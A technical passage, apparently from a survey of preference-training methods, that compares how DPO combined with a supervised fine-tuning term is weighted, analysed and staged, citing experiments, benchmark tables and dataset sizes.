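| 0 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 1.2 | 0.023 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.0047 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 4.6 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 7 | 0.00009 | 1 | 0.001 |

With the summed term, the SFT push on the chosen response starts 20 times as strong as the contrastive push. With the averaged term, the contrastive push starts 50 times as strong as the SFT push and remains stronger until the margin m reaches about 4.6. At this β, a margin of 4.6 means the chosen response's log-probability lead over the rejected response has grown by 46 since the start of training. In the home-address example, it had grown by 12, which gave a margin of 1.2.

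Averaging also makes each token's SFT weight depend on the length of the response. With α at 0.2, that weight is 0.004 in a 50-token refusal and 0.0002 in a 1,000-token explanation, while the contrastive weight is the same in both.

### Does the SFT term dominate?

Cho and colleagues derive the same gradient and calculate that, with β at 0.1 and α at 1, the SFT term contributes at least ten times as much as the contrastive term to the gradient on the chosen response. They conclude that an α large enough to correct DPO's faults makes the SFT term dominate, so the model may overfit and drift far from the reference model.

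The calculation is correct for a summed SFT term, which is how they write the loss. It also applies to CPO as written. But Pang and colleagues, who used these values of α and β, averaged the term over tokens. For a chosen response of 200 tokens, their SFT weight is 0.005, so the contrastive push starts ten times as strong, and the SFT push overtakes it only when the margin reaches about 2.9.

Cho and colleagues also plotted the loss against the probabilities of the two responses, with reference probabilities of 0.4 for the chosen response and 0.1 for the rejected one. With α at 0.01 or 0.1, the plot looked like DPO's, where the loss is low whenever the rejected response's probability is close to zero. With α at 1, the loss was low only where the chosen response was also likely. With α at 10, the loss depended almost entirely on the chosen response's probability, and Cho and colleagues expect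 training at this setting to move the model far from its reference.

These maps show that α matters, but they are a poor guide to what value it should have in a language model, because a response with a probability of 0.4 behaves like a single token, for which summing and averaging are the same. The maps also make it hard to see that, for any α above zero, the loss is lowest where the chosen response has a probability of 1 and the rejected one a probability of 0. Changing α only affects how steeply the loss falls towards that point.

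To observe the drift, Cho and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback, about 640 pairs, with α set to 1. With the SFT term, the probability of the chosen responses approached 1, but the model answered a simple equation with an endless string of fractions, and its average KL divergence from the reference model was 347. Plain DPO drifted further, to 372, so the SFT term cannot be the main cause. Most losses would overfit after so many passes over so few pairs. DPO-Positive drifted less, to 240, and Bounded-DPO least, to 177.

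Bounded-DPO, which replaces the rejected response's probability with a mixture of the current and reference models, changes the balance between the two pushes without any α. If m_B is the margin computed with the mixture, the weights are

push up: β σ(−m_B)

push down: β σ(−m_B) × λ π(y_l | x) / π_mix(y_l | x)

When λ is 0.5, the extra factor in the second line starts at 0.5 and drops to about 0.05 once the rejected response's log-probability has fallen by 3. Making the rejected response less likely can raise m_B by at most β × log 2, or 0.07, which weakens the push on the chosen response only from 0.05 to 0.048. The push weakens substantially only as the chosen response becomes more likely.

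Cho and colleagues then trained on full datasets, for up to three passes. IFEval tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, and the GSM8K models trained on a separate set of reasoning problems:

| Training | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPO with the SFT term | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
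| Bounded-DPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

Bounded-DPO did best in every column, but the gaps are small and each figure comes from a single run. The researchers tuned the learning rate and kept α at 1. They had already fine-tuned their models on the same chosen responses, so the SFT term could add little. They do not say whether they summed or averaged the SFT term, so these results cannot show whether it was too strong or too weak.

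### The SFT term as pessimism about rewards

Most papers add the SFT term to keep the chosen response likely. Liu and colleagues instead derive it from the problem of overestimated rewards. Preference pairs contain little information about responses unlike those in the dataset, so a learned reward can be far too high for some of them, and maximising that reward makes those responses more likely. Liu and colleagues therefore look for the policy that does best against the most pessimistic reward function that still fits the data reasonably well.

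For any policy π, an imagined adversary picks the reward function r that makes this sum as small as possible:

η × average of [r(x, y) − r(x, y_base) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)] + L_BT(r)

Here y is a response from π, y_base is a response from some baseline, such as the chosen responses, and L_BT is the Bradley–Terry loss of r on the preference pairs. The baseline is necessary because only differences between rewards can be learned from comparisons. The last term penalizes the adversary for contradicting the data, and a larger η leads it to contradict them more. The best policy is the one whose minimum is highest. In the earlier three-response example, the data include only comparisons between a and b, so the adversary can give c a very low reward without worsening the fit. A policy that often answers c then scores badly.

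Most of this cancels, although it looks much harder to compute than DPO. Liu and colleagues first swap the order, so that the adversary picks a reward function and the policy then adapts to it. A minimax theorem from 1953 allows the swap if the set of reward functions is compact and the sum behaves like a convex function of r. The KL penalty gives each reward function only one best policy, so the swapped problem leads to the same policy as the original.

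For a fixed reward function, that best policy is the one from the derivation of DPO, π_ref × e^(r/β) / Z(x), and its average reward minus the KL penalty is β log Z(x). The adversary therefore minimises

η × average of [β log Z(x) − r(x, y_base)] + L_BT(r)

Substituting r = β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z(x) cancels log Z(x) and turns the Bradley–Terry loss into the DPO loss. Apart from a constant, what remains is

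L_DPO − ηβ × average of log π(y_base | x)

This is DPO with an SFT term and α = ηβ, which Liu and colleagues call regularized preference optimization (RPO). The baseline in the derivation can be any responses that the data cover well, including samples from the starting model, and doesn't have to be the chosen responses. The derivation therefore justifies imitation as protection against overrated responses, not as a way to learn from the best ones.

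### What the guarantee covers

Liu and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the resulting policy can fall short of any comparison policy π_c. With N preference pairs, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the shortfall in average true reward is at most

[√6 (1 + e^R)² (C² + 1) ι + 4 KL(π_c ‖ π_ref)] / (4√N)

R is the largest possible reward, ι grows with the variety of reward functions considered and with the confidence required, and C measures coverage. Quadrupling the number of pairs halves the bound.

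C is the largest ratio between two errors that any reward function can have. The numerator is its average error when comparing the comparison policy's responses with the baseline's, and the denominator is its root-mean-square error on pairs like those in the dataset. C is small if every reward function that is accurate on the data is also accurate on the comparison policy's responses. It can be infinite if that policy produces responses that are never compared in the data. The guarantee requires C to be finite only for the comparison policy, so the data don't have to cover bad responses. If the chosen responses are the baseline, it is roughly enough for them to cover the comparison policy's responses. For requests like the one for a home address, the bound can guarantee refusals about as good as those in the data, but it gives no guarantee relative to a policy that refuses in a better way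 that no pair contains.

The proof weighs a reward function's error against its fit. Because the trained policy is the best one against the adversary, its shortfall is at most the largest value, over all reward functions, of

error on the comparison policy's responses + [L_BT(true reward) − L_BT(r)] / η

plus β times the comparison policy's KL divergence. Let Δ be the root-mean-square error of r on the data. Coverage limits the first part to CΔ. A reward function with a large Δ also tends to fit the observed preferences worse than the true reward does, which limits the second part to −2κ²Δ²/η plus an allowance for chance, where κ = 1/(1 + e^R)². A line minus a parabola has a maximum, and here CΔ − 2κ²Δ²/η never exceeds C²η/(8κ²). A smaller η lowers this maximum but raises the allowance for chance, which is proportional to 1/(ηN). Setting η in proportion to 1/√N balances the two, and β is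 1/√N as well.

The bound's rate is more informative than its size. If R is 5, the factor (1 + e^R)² is about 22,000. Under the optimistic assumptions that C and ι are both 1 and the KL term is 0, the bound with 60,000 pairs allows a shortfall of 112, although no two rewards can differ by more than 5. If R is 1, the bound is a useful 0.07, but then no response can have more than a 73% chance of being preferred to another. The theorem also concerns the exact solution of the optimisation problem over a well-behaved set of reward functions. It doesn't show that gradient descent on a neural network finds that solution, so it cannot rule out likelihood displacement during training.

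Since η and β both shrink as 1/√N, their product α shrinks as 1/N. According to the theory, imitation should therefore get less weight as the amount of data grows, because there is less uncertainty to be pessimistic about.

The experiments follow the recipes of two released chat models, Zephyr-7b-beta, which started from Mistral 7B and trained on about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and Zephyr-7b-gemma, which trained on a mixture of about 7,000 pairs. Liu and colleagues kept the other settings the same and added the SFT term on the chosen responses. In both cases the chosen responses ended up much more likely than under DPO. The benchmark results were:

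| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | AlpacaEval 2, raw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta recipe, before preference training | 5.09 | 7.19% | 4.69% |
| Beta recipe, DPO | 7.28 | 21.15% | 17.27% |
| Beta recipe, RPO | 7.38 | 23.28% | 21.01% |
| Gemma recipe, before preference training | 7.27 | 8.35% | 4.61% |
| Gemma recipe, DPO | 7.69 | 15.36% | 13.69% |
| Gemma recipe, RPO | 7.92 | 15.51% | 13.85% |

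RPO was ahead throughout, but most of the improvement came from DPO, and on AlpacaEval 2 the gain with the Gemma recipe was negligible. GPT-4 gave RPO win rates of 56% and 54% against DPO on 150 held-out prompts per recipe, too few to rule out chance for either result. Liu and colleagues used an η of 0.005 for both recipes, although under their theory the smaller dataset should have a value about three times as large, other things being equal.

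### Choosing α

The most direct test of different weights is in an appendix to *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* by Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026). They combined DPO with an SFT term on the chosen response and trained Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback with the weight α at 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. An α of 0.03 gave the best result on AlpacaEval 2.

Their formula sums the SFT loss over tokens, but their description implies an average. They stopped at an SFT weight of 0.5 because the weighted SFT loss was then about as large as the DPO loss at the start of training. The DPO loss always starts at log 2, or 0.69, so the unweighted SFT loss must have been about 1.4. That is a normal loss per token and corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.25. If 1.4 were the total for a 200-token response, the average token probability would have to be above 0.99.

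Even the best weight improved the results only slightly. The length-adjusted win rate rose from 24.3% to 26.1%, while the raw win rate stayed at 21.9%. The model gave the chosen response the higher probability in 56.3% of held-out pairs, up from 55.9%. Yuan and colleagues chose α by its score on the same benchmark that they report, which tends to inflate the result. They don't report how this model did at mathematics, where Pang and colleagues found the largest gains from an SFT term.

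The following table puts the published settings on a common scale, for a chosen response of 200 tokens:

| Source | β | α | SFT weight | Contrastive weight at m = 0 | Margin at which they are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | 0.1 | 1, averaged | 0.005 | 0.05 | 2.9 |
| Llama 3, if averaged | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 4.6 |
| Yuan and colleagues, best setting | 0.01 | 0.03, averaged | 0.00015 | 0.005 | 4.2 |
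| Liu and colleagues, beta recipe | 0.01 | 0.00005, summed | 0.00005 | 0.005 | 5.3 |
| Cho and colleagues, as written | 0.1 | 1, summed | 1 | 0.05 | None; the SFT weight is always larger |

The row for Liu and colleagues depends on the assumptions that their code follows their formula and that the 0.01 listed as "eta" among their training settings is β. In the first four rows, the contrastive push starts out between 10 and 100 times as strong as the SFT push. The values of α are hard to compare without the conversion. The α of Yuan and colleagues (0.03) is 600 times that of Liu and colleagues (0.00005), but the resulting weights differ only by a factor of three.

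Yuan and colleagues prefer a modified DPO, which they call Hybrid-DPO or HyPO. Suppose the reference model gives the rejected response a log-probability 3 higher than the chosen one, and the model in training still gives it one that is 1 higher. With β at 1, the margin m is 2 and the factor σ(−m) has dropped from 0.5 to 0.12, although the model still ranks the pair wrongly. HyPO sets the reference model's difference to zero on such pairs, which keeps the factor at 0.73. In the same comparison, HyPO reached a win rate of 28.8% with length adjustment and 28.5% without.

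But HyPO strengthens both pushes equally, so it doesn't replace the SFT term's extra push on the chosen response. A fuller version of HyPO, with a better reference model and an added margin, lowered Llama-3-Instruct's GSM8K score from 74.8% to 70.3%, while DPO lowered it to 73.5%.

### Why no fixed weight suits a whole run

An SFT weight as small as one-tenth or one-fiftieth can still prevent likelihood displacement. This is because gradient entanglement can make the contrastive loss's upward push on the preferred response and downward push on the rejected one largely cancel, while the SFT push remains intact.

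Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics Beyond Likelihood Displacement*, work out how large the extra push has to be. They point out that preference losses of many kinds update the model along the same two directions, g_w and g_l, and differ only in the weights on them. If d_w is the weight of the push up and d_l that of the push down, a small step has these effects:

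change in log π(y_w | x) ∝ d_w ‖g_w‖² − d_l (g_w · g_l)

change in log π(y_l | x) ∝ d_w (g_w · g_l) − d_l ‖g_l‖²

With equal weights, these are the formulas for gradient entanglement in DPO. When the inner product is positive, which is typical, the chosen response doesn't fall and the rejected one doesn't rise as long as

(g_w · g_l) / ‖g_w‖² ≤ d_w / d_l ≤ ‖g_l‖² / (g_w · g_l)

Chen and colleagues call this range the disentanglement band. In the earlier made-up example, with ‖g_w‖² at 4, ‖g_l‖² at 9 and an inner product of 5, the band runs from 1.25 to 1.8. DPO's ratio is always 1, which is below the band, so the probability of the chosen response falls.

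An SFT term raises the ratio to 1 + α / (βσ(−m)). With β at 0.1 and α at 0.02 on the summed loss, equivalent to 4 on the loss averaged over 200 tokens, the ratio starts at 1.4, inside the band. By the time the margin m reaches 1.2, the ratio is 1.86 and the rejected response's log-probability has begun to rise too. If the gradients stayed the same, the margin would stop growing at about 2.6, where both responses' log-probabilities rise equally. The contrastive term would not vanish, because any fall in the margin would strengthen it again.

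The same formula suggests why a small α can be enough. With the settings of Pang and colleagues and a 200-token response, the ratio is 1.1 at the start but 1.42 at a margin of 2. The fading of the contrastive term, which Cho and colleagues treat as a defect, gives a weak SFT term more influence later in training. The protection is therefore weakest at the beginning. Because the band differs from pair to pair, no single α keeps every pair inside it.

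Chen and colleagues therefore adjust the ratio during training. Their method, reward calibration, rescales the two gradients to move the ratio towards the band, without changing the loss. It works with many losses, and they report that it often improved both the behaviour of the probabilities and the benchmark results. But it still trains on every pair, whether or not the pair is worth learning from. When both responses are refusals, filtering out the pair, as Razin and colleagues did, addresses the problem more directly.

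Some losses are designed to rebalance the pushes. In DIL-BCE, which Chen and colleagues examine, each weight depends only on its own response. The chosen response's weight, d_w, is σ(−gain) and the rejected response's weight, d_l, is σ(gain), where the gain is the change in log-probability from the reference. Suppose the log-probability of the refusal in the home-address pair has fallen from −40 to −42 and that of the address from −35 to −49. DPO gives both pushes a weight of 0.023, while DIL-BCE gives the push on the refusal a weight of 0.88 and the push on the address almost none. When Chen and colleagues trained Mistral 7B with each loss separately, the margin grew in both cases, but the chosen responses became less likely along with the rejected ones only under DPO.

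### The objection to imitation

In *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, Guo, Li and Chen (2025) object that extra supervised signals may compromise the original aim of alignment. The effect of an SFT term depends on its weight, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose that 60 of 100 annotators prefer response A to response B, the dataset includes all 100 labels, and the reference model produces only these two responses, with equal probability. With β at 0.1, the DPO loss is lowest when A has a probability of 98%, because the odds of A at that point are the annotators' odds, 1.5, raised to the tenth power. The SFT loss is lowest at 60%, the share of annotators who chose A. The combined loss is lowest at 61% with an SFT weight of 1, and at 98% with a weight of 0.001.

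So a strong SFT term changes what the model learns, and whether the change is harmful depends on the question. If B discloses a home address and the 40 labels in its favour are mistakes, 98% is clearly better, but if A and B take different sides of a moral dispute, 61% represents the annotators more faithfully.

The SFT term can also cause overfitting. Its weight stays constant, but each token's contribution to the gradient shrinks as the token's probability approaches 1. The term therefore keeps training the model to imitate the chosen response until the model can reproduce it almost word for word. Cho and colleagues saw this after 100 passes, but it is much less likely after one to three passes with a small weight.

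Even if the SFT term distorts the original objective, DPO alone arguably does not optimize that objective faithfully either. When each pair has a single label, the DPO loss is lowest at an infinite margin, and it does not determine the probability of responses outside the pairs. According to Liu and colleagues, the SFT term restores some of the caution that a finite dataset calls for. This argument is convincing for a small α, but it does not justify a weight so large that the contrastive term has little effect.

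### Repairing the contrastive term instead

Guo and colleagues try to fill the gap without an imitation term. They show that the DPO loss, averaged over all possible pairs, has the same gradient as a sum of two parts. One part raises or lowers each response's log-probability according to how often it wins its comparisons. The other is a regulariser that needs no preference labels and penalises differences between the responses' gains in log-probability over the reference model. Ordinary DPO applies the regulariser only to the labelled pairs, so the log-probabilities of both responses in a pair can fall together without penalty.

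Proximalized preference optimization applies the regulariser to every response. Since nobody can list every response, it treats all those outside the dataset as a single response, whose probability is 1 minus the total probability of the labelled responses. This adds almost no computation. An optimal solution exists only if the regulariser has enough weight, so this method also requires choosing that weight.

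At the optimum, the total probability of the responses outside the data has a fixed ratio to their total reference probability. Preferred responses have a higher ratio and dispreferred ones a lower ratio. In the three-response example, DPO could end with a at 0.09 and c at 0.91, which are 0.2 and 9.1 times their reference probabilities. The full regulariser excludes this because a must have the highest ratio of the three, so a cannot end below its original 0.45. Guo and colleagues report results as good as DPO's or better. But the method fixes only the total probability of the unlabelled responses, so a bad one can still gain probability while a good one loses it.

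*SLIME*, by Afanasyev and Iov, is a useful test of whether a repaired contrastive term makes imitation unnecessary, because it combines such a term with an SFT term. The contrastive term switches off once the chosen response's average log-probability per token exceeds the rejected response's by 1.5. The SFT term, also averaged per token, has a fixed weight of 0.1. The contrastive push is about 12 times as strong as the SFT push when the two responses have equal average log-probabilities, according to the gradient in the paper's appendix.

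Afanasyev and Iov removed one part at a time when training Gemma3-4B. Without the SFT term, the MT-Bench score fell from 6.15 to 5.21, close to DPO's 5.15. Removing any other part left it at 5.74 or higher. Limiting the contrastive term therefore did not replace the SFT term in this case, though the evidence comes from one small model and one dataset.

SLIME also penalises very low probabilities for tokens in the rejected response, because these tokens are often part of sound grammar or partly correct reasoning. With the default settings, a rejected token with a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.01 to the loss before averaging, and one at 0.01 adds 2.1. The penalty makes sense when the rejected response is the weaker of two acceptable answers, but in the home-address pair it would work against making the house number improbable.

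## Training on both objectives at once or one after the other

The choice of α matters only when the contrastive and SFT terms act in the same training step. Many developers instead run SFT as a separate stage before preference training. It is also possible to train the same starting model twice, once with each loss, and merge the resulting weight changes. The three arrangements differ in the data they need and in what they can lose:

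| Arrangement | Data | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| SFT first, contrastive training second | Demonstrations, then preference pairs | The second stage can overwrite what the first taught |
| Both losses throughout | Preference pairs alone if the SFT term targets the chosen responses, otherwise both datasets together | Skills that appear in neither dataset can fade |
| Separate training, then merging | Both datasets, but never at the same time | The two sets of weight changes can cancel each other |

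Developers can also combine these arrangements. Llama 3 went through an SFT stage and then through DPO with an SFT term.

### Protecting chosen responses or earlier skills

An SFT term, which researchers often say prevents forgetting, preserves different behavior depending on the text it trains the model to produce. When that text is the chosen responses, the term keeps them likely. The DPO loss alone does not guarantee this, as *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) also shows.

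In the home-address pair, this term protects the refusal. It does little to preserve the Python skills the model learned earlier from demonstrations, unless the preference set also contains good Python code. An SFT term on those demonstrations would keep training those skills but would not directly protect the refusal.

DPO's reference model doesn't keep the model from forgetting what it learned in supervised fine-tuning, because the loss measures drift only on the responses in the preference set. In *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024) argue that even a KL penalty cannot prevent forgetting when the preference data differ from the demonstrations.

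When the chosen responses are the model's own samples, as they were when Meng and colleagues added an SFT term to SimPO, a single SFT term can both train the model to imitate those responses and rehearse its earlier skills.

An SFT term on the chosen response adds almost no computation, because DPO already computes that response's log-probability. An SFT term on demonstrations from another dataset requires a separate pass through the model.

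### How the second stage can undo the first

Fernando and colleagues prove that sequential training can settle at a poor compromise however long it runs. They measure the compromise by

λ × DPO loss + (1 − λ) × SFT loss

which is equivalent to a combined loss with α = (1 − λ) / λ. Their proof uses a model with a single parameter, θ, trained on one preference pair and one demonstration. Each prompt has only two possible responses. The probabilities of the chosen response y_w and the demonstrated response y are

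π(y_w | x₁) = 1 / (1 + e^(θ/2))

π(y | x₂) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ/2))

DPO pushes θ down and SFT pushes it up, even though their labels do not contradict each other, since the prompts are different. With equal weights, the weighted loss is lowest at θ = −5. If DPO runs first and SFT follows for the same number of steps, θ ends at 0 or above once the stages are long enough. The weighted loss is then at least 0.25 above its minimum, and more steps do not close the gap.

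This order applies when someone fine-tunes an already aligned model on new demonstrations. The usual order, SFT and then DPO, does no better in this example. Suppose θ starts at 0 and the model produced by SFT becomes DPO's reference. With β at 1 and equal step sizes, DPO moves θ by the same amount as SFT did but in the opposite direction, which returns it to 0. The demonstrated response then has a probability of 50%, the same as before SFT.

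The theorem shows that sequential training can fail, but not that it usually does, since a language model has billions of parameters and can often fit both datasets. Fernando and colleagues looked for conflicts in their real data by matching similar prompts across the two datasets. Some matched prompts had very different target responses, which might indicate a conflict. But the prompts were similar mainly in sentence structure, not meaning, and the researchers acknowledge that this evidence is less conclusive than their constructed example.

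### Alternating between the two losses

Fernando and colleagues compared sequential training with three joint methods:

- Mix computes both losses at every step and minimises their weighted sum.
- ALRIGHT uses one loss per step, choosing DPO with probability λ and SFT otherwise. On average this optimises the same sum. For a simplified model, they prove that the gap to the best compromise shrinks towards zero, at a rate of log T / √T after T steps.
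- MAXRIGHT checks how far each loss is from its lowest attainable value, weights the two gaps by λ and 1 − λ, and trains on the loss with the larger one. It needs separate training runs beforehand to estimate the lowest values.

To save memory, MAXRIGHT can compare the losses every few steps instead of at every step. Checking every 10 steps was enough in the main Pythia-1B experiments, but the model swung back and forth between the two objectives when checks were 1,000 steps apart.

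The Pythia-1B experiments show the effect of order most clearly. When DPO came first, the sequential models favoured the SFT objective, even with five passes of DPO and only one of SFT. When SFT came first, sequential training did better than the joint methods on the DPO loss, but the same or worse on the SFT loss.

For Llama-3-8B, the researchers used 24,000 demonstrations written by GPT-4 and 6,000 preference pairs from HH-RLHF. The sequential runs divided four passes between SFT and then DPO, with three, two or one of them for SFT. The table shows accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, followed by the win rate against HH-RLHF responses, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge:

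| Training | λ = 0.25 (α = 3) | λ = 0.5 (α = 1) | λ = 0.75 (α = 0.33) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, then DPO | 73.18 / 57.19 | 72.80 / 65.62 | 72.68 / 59.38 |
| Mix | 73.45 / 81.88 | 73.40 / 84.22 | 72.29 / 88.42 |
| ALRIGHT | 74.66 / 88.28 | 72.65 / 85.78 | 75.50 / 87.34 |
| MAXRIGHT | 72.35 / 86.56 | 73.42 / 86.09 | 74.24 / 83.75 |

Joint training raised the win rate by 19 to 31 points. MMLU scores differed by at most 3 points, with joint training sometimes higher and sometimes lower, although the paper says ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT consistently beat the baselines on this test. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) rates the forgetting in this study as low, at about 2% on MMLU.

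The large gain in win rate is harder to interpret. DPO came last in the sequential runs, so if the last stage dominated, these models should have done well on HH-RLHF prompts. DPO may have displaced the detailed style of the GPT-4 demonstrations, which a GPT-4 judge may prefer. In an example from the paper about storing coffee grounds, ALRIGHT's answer is more than twice as long as the HH-RLHF response, and the win rate does not adjust for length. The joint methods also had an early-stopping rule that sequential training lacked, and Mix applied both losses throughout, while sequential training divided its passes between them.

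Mix took up to 58% longer than sequential training on Llama-3-8B. ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT took about as long as sequential training, apart from MAXRIGHT's preliminary runs. They therefore offer most of the benefit of joint training on two datasets with little extra training time.

In Pang and colleagues' experiments, the combined loss also beat SFT followed by DPO. This comparison is cleaner because both arrangements imitated the same chosen solutions. *SRFT* (2025) reports a similar advantage with reinforcement learning. In its preliminary experiment, adding the SFT loss to the reinforcement learning loss was more efficient than running the stages in sequence. After 350 steps of SFT, the sequential model temporarily got worse when reinforcement learning began.

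A second training stage can also improve some answers while making others worse. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), which tests training data built from normative frameworks, adding DPO after SFT caused failures on some prompts that the SFT-only model had handled acceptably. It improved the answers to more prompts than it harmed, but the overall gain was not statistically conclusive.

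### Merging two sets of weight changes

In *PAFT*, Pentyala, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained on the two objectives in parallel, starting from the same pretrained model. One run used SFT on 200,000 dialogues from UltraChat, and the other used DPO on UltraFeedback. Each run produced an adapter, a compact set of changes to the model's weights. The researchers then combined the two adapters and added the result to the original model.

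The weight changes from SFT and DPO can interfere when they are added together. If SFT raises a weight by 0.02 and DPO lowers it by 0.02, the weight ends up where it began. Pentyala and colleagues found that DPO left most weights almost unchanged, whereas SFT changed many of them slightly. They therefore added a term to the SFT loss that penalizes the total size of the weight changes, which left more than 90% of the SFT changes close to zero.

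They tried five ways of merging. Task arithmetic adds the two sets of changes. TIES discards the smallest changes, picks the dominant direction for each weight, and averages only the changes in that direction. The table shows average scores on six benchmarks, including MMLU, TruthfulQA and GSM8K, with ranges across the five merging methods:

| Training | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 60.7 | 62.5 |
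| SFT, then DPO | 63.5 | 58.8 |
| SFT with the penalty, then DPO | 63.9 | 58.9 |
| SFT and DPO, merged | 57.3 to 64.7 | 60.9 to 65.8 |
| SFT with the penalty and DPO, merged | 64.1 to 65.2 | 65.2 to 66.3 |

The penalty made merging much more reliable. With TIES on Mistral-7B, it raised the average from 58.9 to 65.2. Pentyala and colleagues report the same pattern with ORPO in place of DPO.

The researchers attribute the advantage of joint over sequential training to forgetting during the DPO stage, but the Mistral results support this only weakly. The pretrained model scored 60.9, slightly more than after SFT, so SFT produced little gain on these benchmarks for DPO to erase. DPO alone reached 63.3, almost as much as SFT followed by DPO. On Llama-3-8B, the DPO stage clearly lowered performance, since the sequential model scored below the model trained with SFT alone. However, the researchers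 took their training settings from Zephyr, which is based on Mistral, and settings chosen for Llama might have avoided the drop.

Pentyala and colleagues did not compare merging against training on a combined loss. They also point out that a merged model is awkward to correct later, because further SFT may make it forget what it learned, and training a new adapter means merging again.

### Replacing the first SFT stage

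Plain DPO is a poor substitute for SFT when it starts from a pretrained model. *Auto-Formulating Dynamic Programming Problems with Large Language Models* (2025) tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model that had to turn written problems into mathematical ones. The model solved 9.1% of them before either kind of training, 18.9% after DPO alone, 34.1% after SFT alone, and 40.2% after SFT followed by DPO. *When Inverse Data Outperforms* (2025), which used about 2,000 reasoning examples, also found that DPO did worse without SFT first.

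SFT teaches the model, among other things, the format of an answer. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compares five sequences of training stages, all of which begin with SFT because the later stages and the evaluation require the model to answer with an option number.

Additional SFT may not help a model that already follows instructions. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) tested this with direct Nash optimization, another preference-training method. For Llama, the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o was 44.9% with a separate SFT stage first and 45.3% without one. Mistral did worse with the SFT stage, possibly because SFT had already lowered its win rate against an older GPT-4 by 3.6 points.

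ORPO includes its own SFT term and is meant to make a separate SFT stage unnecessary. In *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU*, Feng and Pilanci (2026) compared DPO and ORPO with their own method, COALA, which freezes the language model and trains a small network to guide its choice of words. They started from models with and without SFT on the task data. DPO often failed to beat a large SFT-trained model unless it started from one. Of the three methods, ORPO depended least on the starting model.

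Feng and Pilanci give no figures for this difference. Their published win rates come from models that had been through SFT, so the size of ORPO's advantage without SFT is unknown. With SFT first, ORPO was clearly weaker than DPO. After training on UltraFeedback, Llama-3.1-8B had a length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 score of 12.9% with ORPO and 18.9% with DPO, compared with 7.4% for SFT alone. ORPO may therefore depend less on its starting point partly because it benefits less from a good one. However, Hong and colleagues had found ORPO about as good as SFT followed by DPO on Mistral 7B, so the ranking probably depends on the training settings.

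On Llama-3.1-8B, skipping the SFT stage also reduced total computation by only about 6%, because ORPO needed about 20% more computation than DPO.

A combined loss on preference pairs can replace a separate supervised fine-tuning stage only for skills that the chosen responses demonstrate. If the pairs cover only privacy and politeness, the model still needs to learn programming from other data. Fernando and colleagues object that methods such as ORPO restrict the use of separate datasets for the two objectives. Zeng and colleagues describe a single-stage framework without this restriction, called Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback, which uses demonstrations and preference pairs together to train a reward model and a policy. It still needs demonstrations, which they say typically cost more to collect than preferences.

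## How much preference data the method needs

A combined loss can work without separate demonstrations, but it still needs preference pairs, and these methods are reputed to need many. The survey *Fine-tuning Large Language Models with Limited Data* (2024) describes preference alignment as out of reach for most organisations, partly because it requires large-scale human annotation. It lists a requirement of 10,000 or more preference examples for direct methods such as DPO, though that number looks like a rule of thumb rather than a measured minimum.

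Bernardelle and Demartini (2024), in *Optimizing LLMs with Direct Preferences*, ran DPO on varying percentages of a combined preference dataset and found that more data generally improved performance and made it more stable. This trend does not show that a small dataset fails.

The datasets in common use are large. The table includes two that were used to train recent open models. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) give the size of the Tülu 3 set in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, and *Olmo 3* (2025), a technical report from the Allen Institute for AI, gives the size of the Olmo 3 set.

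| Dataset | Size | How the chosen response was picked |
|---|---|---|
| TL;DR summaries | 64,000 comparisons | By people |
| HH-RLHF | About 161,000 pairs | By people |
| UltraFeedback | About 60,000 prompts | By an AI judge |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | 271,000 prompts | By GPT-4o |
| Olmo 3 Think (2025) | 200,000 prompts | Larger model over smaller one |
| Pang and colleagues, GSM8K | 55,000 to 60,000 pairs | By the correct final answer |
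| CPO, translation | About 22,000 pairs | Mostly by automatic scoring |
| Liu and colleagues, Gemma recipe | About 7,000 pairs | Mixed sources |

These totals are small compared with the rest of the training. SFT for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model, which writes out its reasoning before answering, used about 2.25 million examples, 11 times the number of preference prompts. Only about 12,000 of the 200,000 preference prompts came from safety datasets, and most of the others concerned chat, mathematics, code and science. A dataset's total size is therefore a poor measure of how much a model can learn from it about values.

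The Olmo 3 developers also treated the number of pairs as a setting to tune, like the learning rate, because they got better results by stopping early, before more pairs made the model worse.

### How little a label contains

A preference label answers one yes-or-no question, so it carries at most one bit of information, and less if it is sometimes wrong. Suppose that either response is equally likely to be the better one and that annotators pick the better one 73% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model predicts this accuracy when the better response leads by one point of reward. The uncertainty that remains after seeing the label is

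−0.73 × log₂ 0.73 − 0.27 × log₂ 0.27 = 0.33 + 0.51 = 0.84 bits

so the label has removed only 0.16 bits. At that rate, the 64,000 TL;DR comparisons contain about 10,000 bits, or 1.3 kilobytes, which is as much as a few paragraphs of plain text. Labels from an AI judge may contain even less. Geng and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-4 agrees with human annotators about 65% of the time. At that accuracy a label carries 0.07 bits, and it takes more than twice as many labels to convey the same amount.

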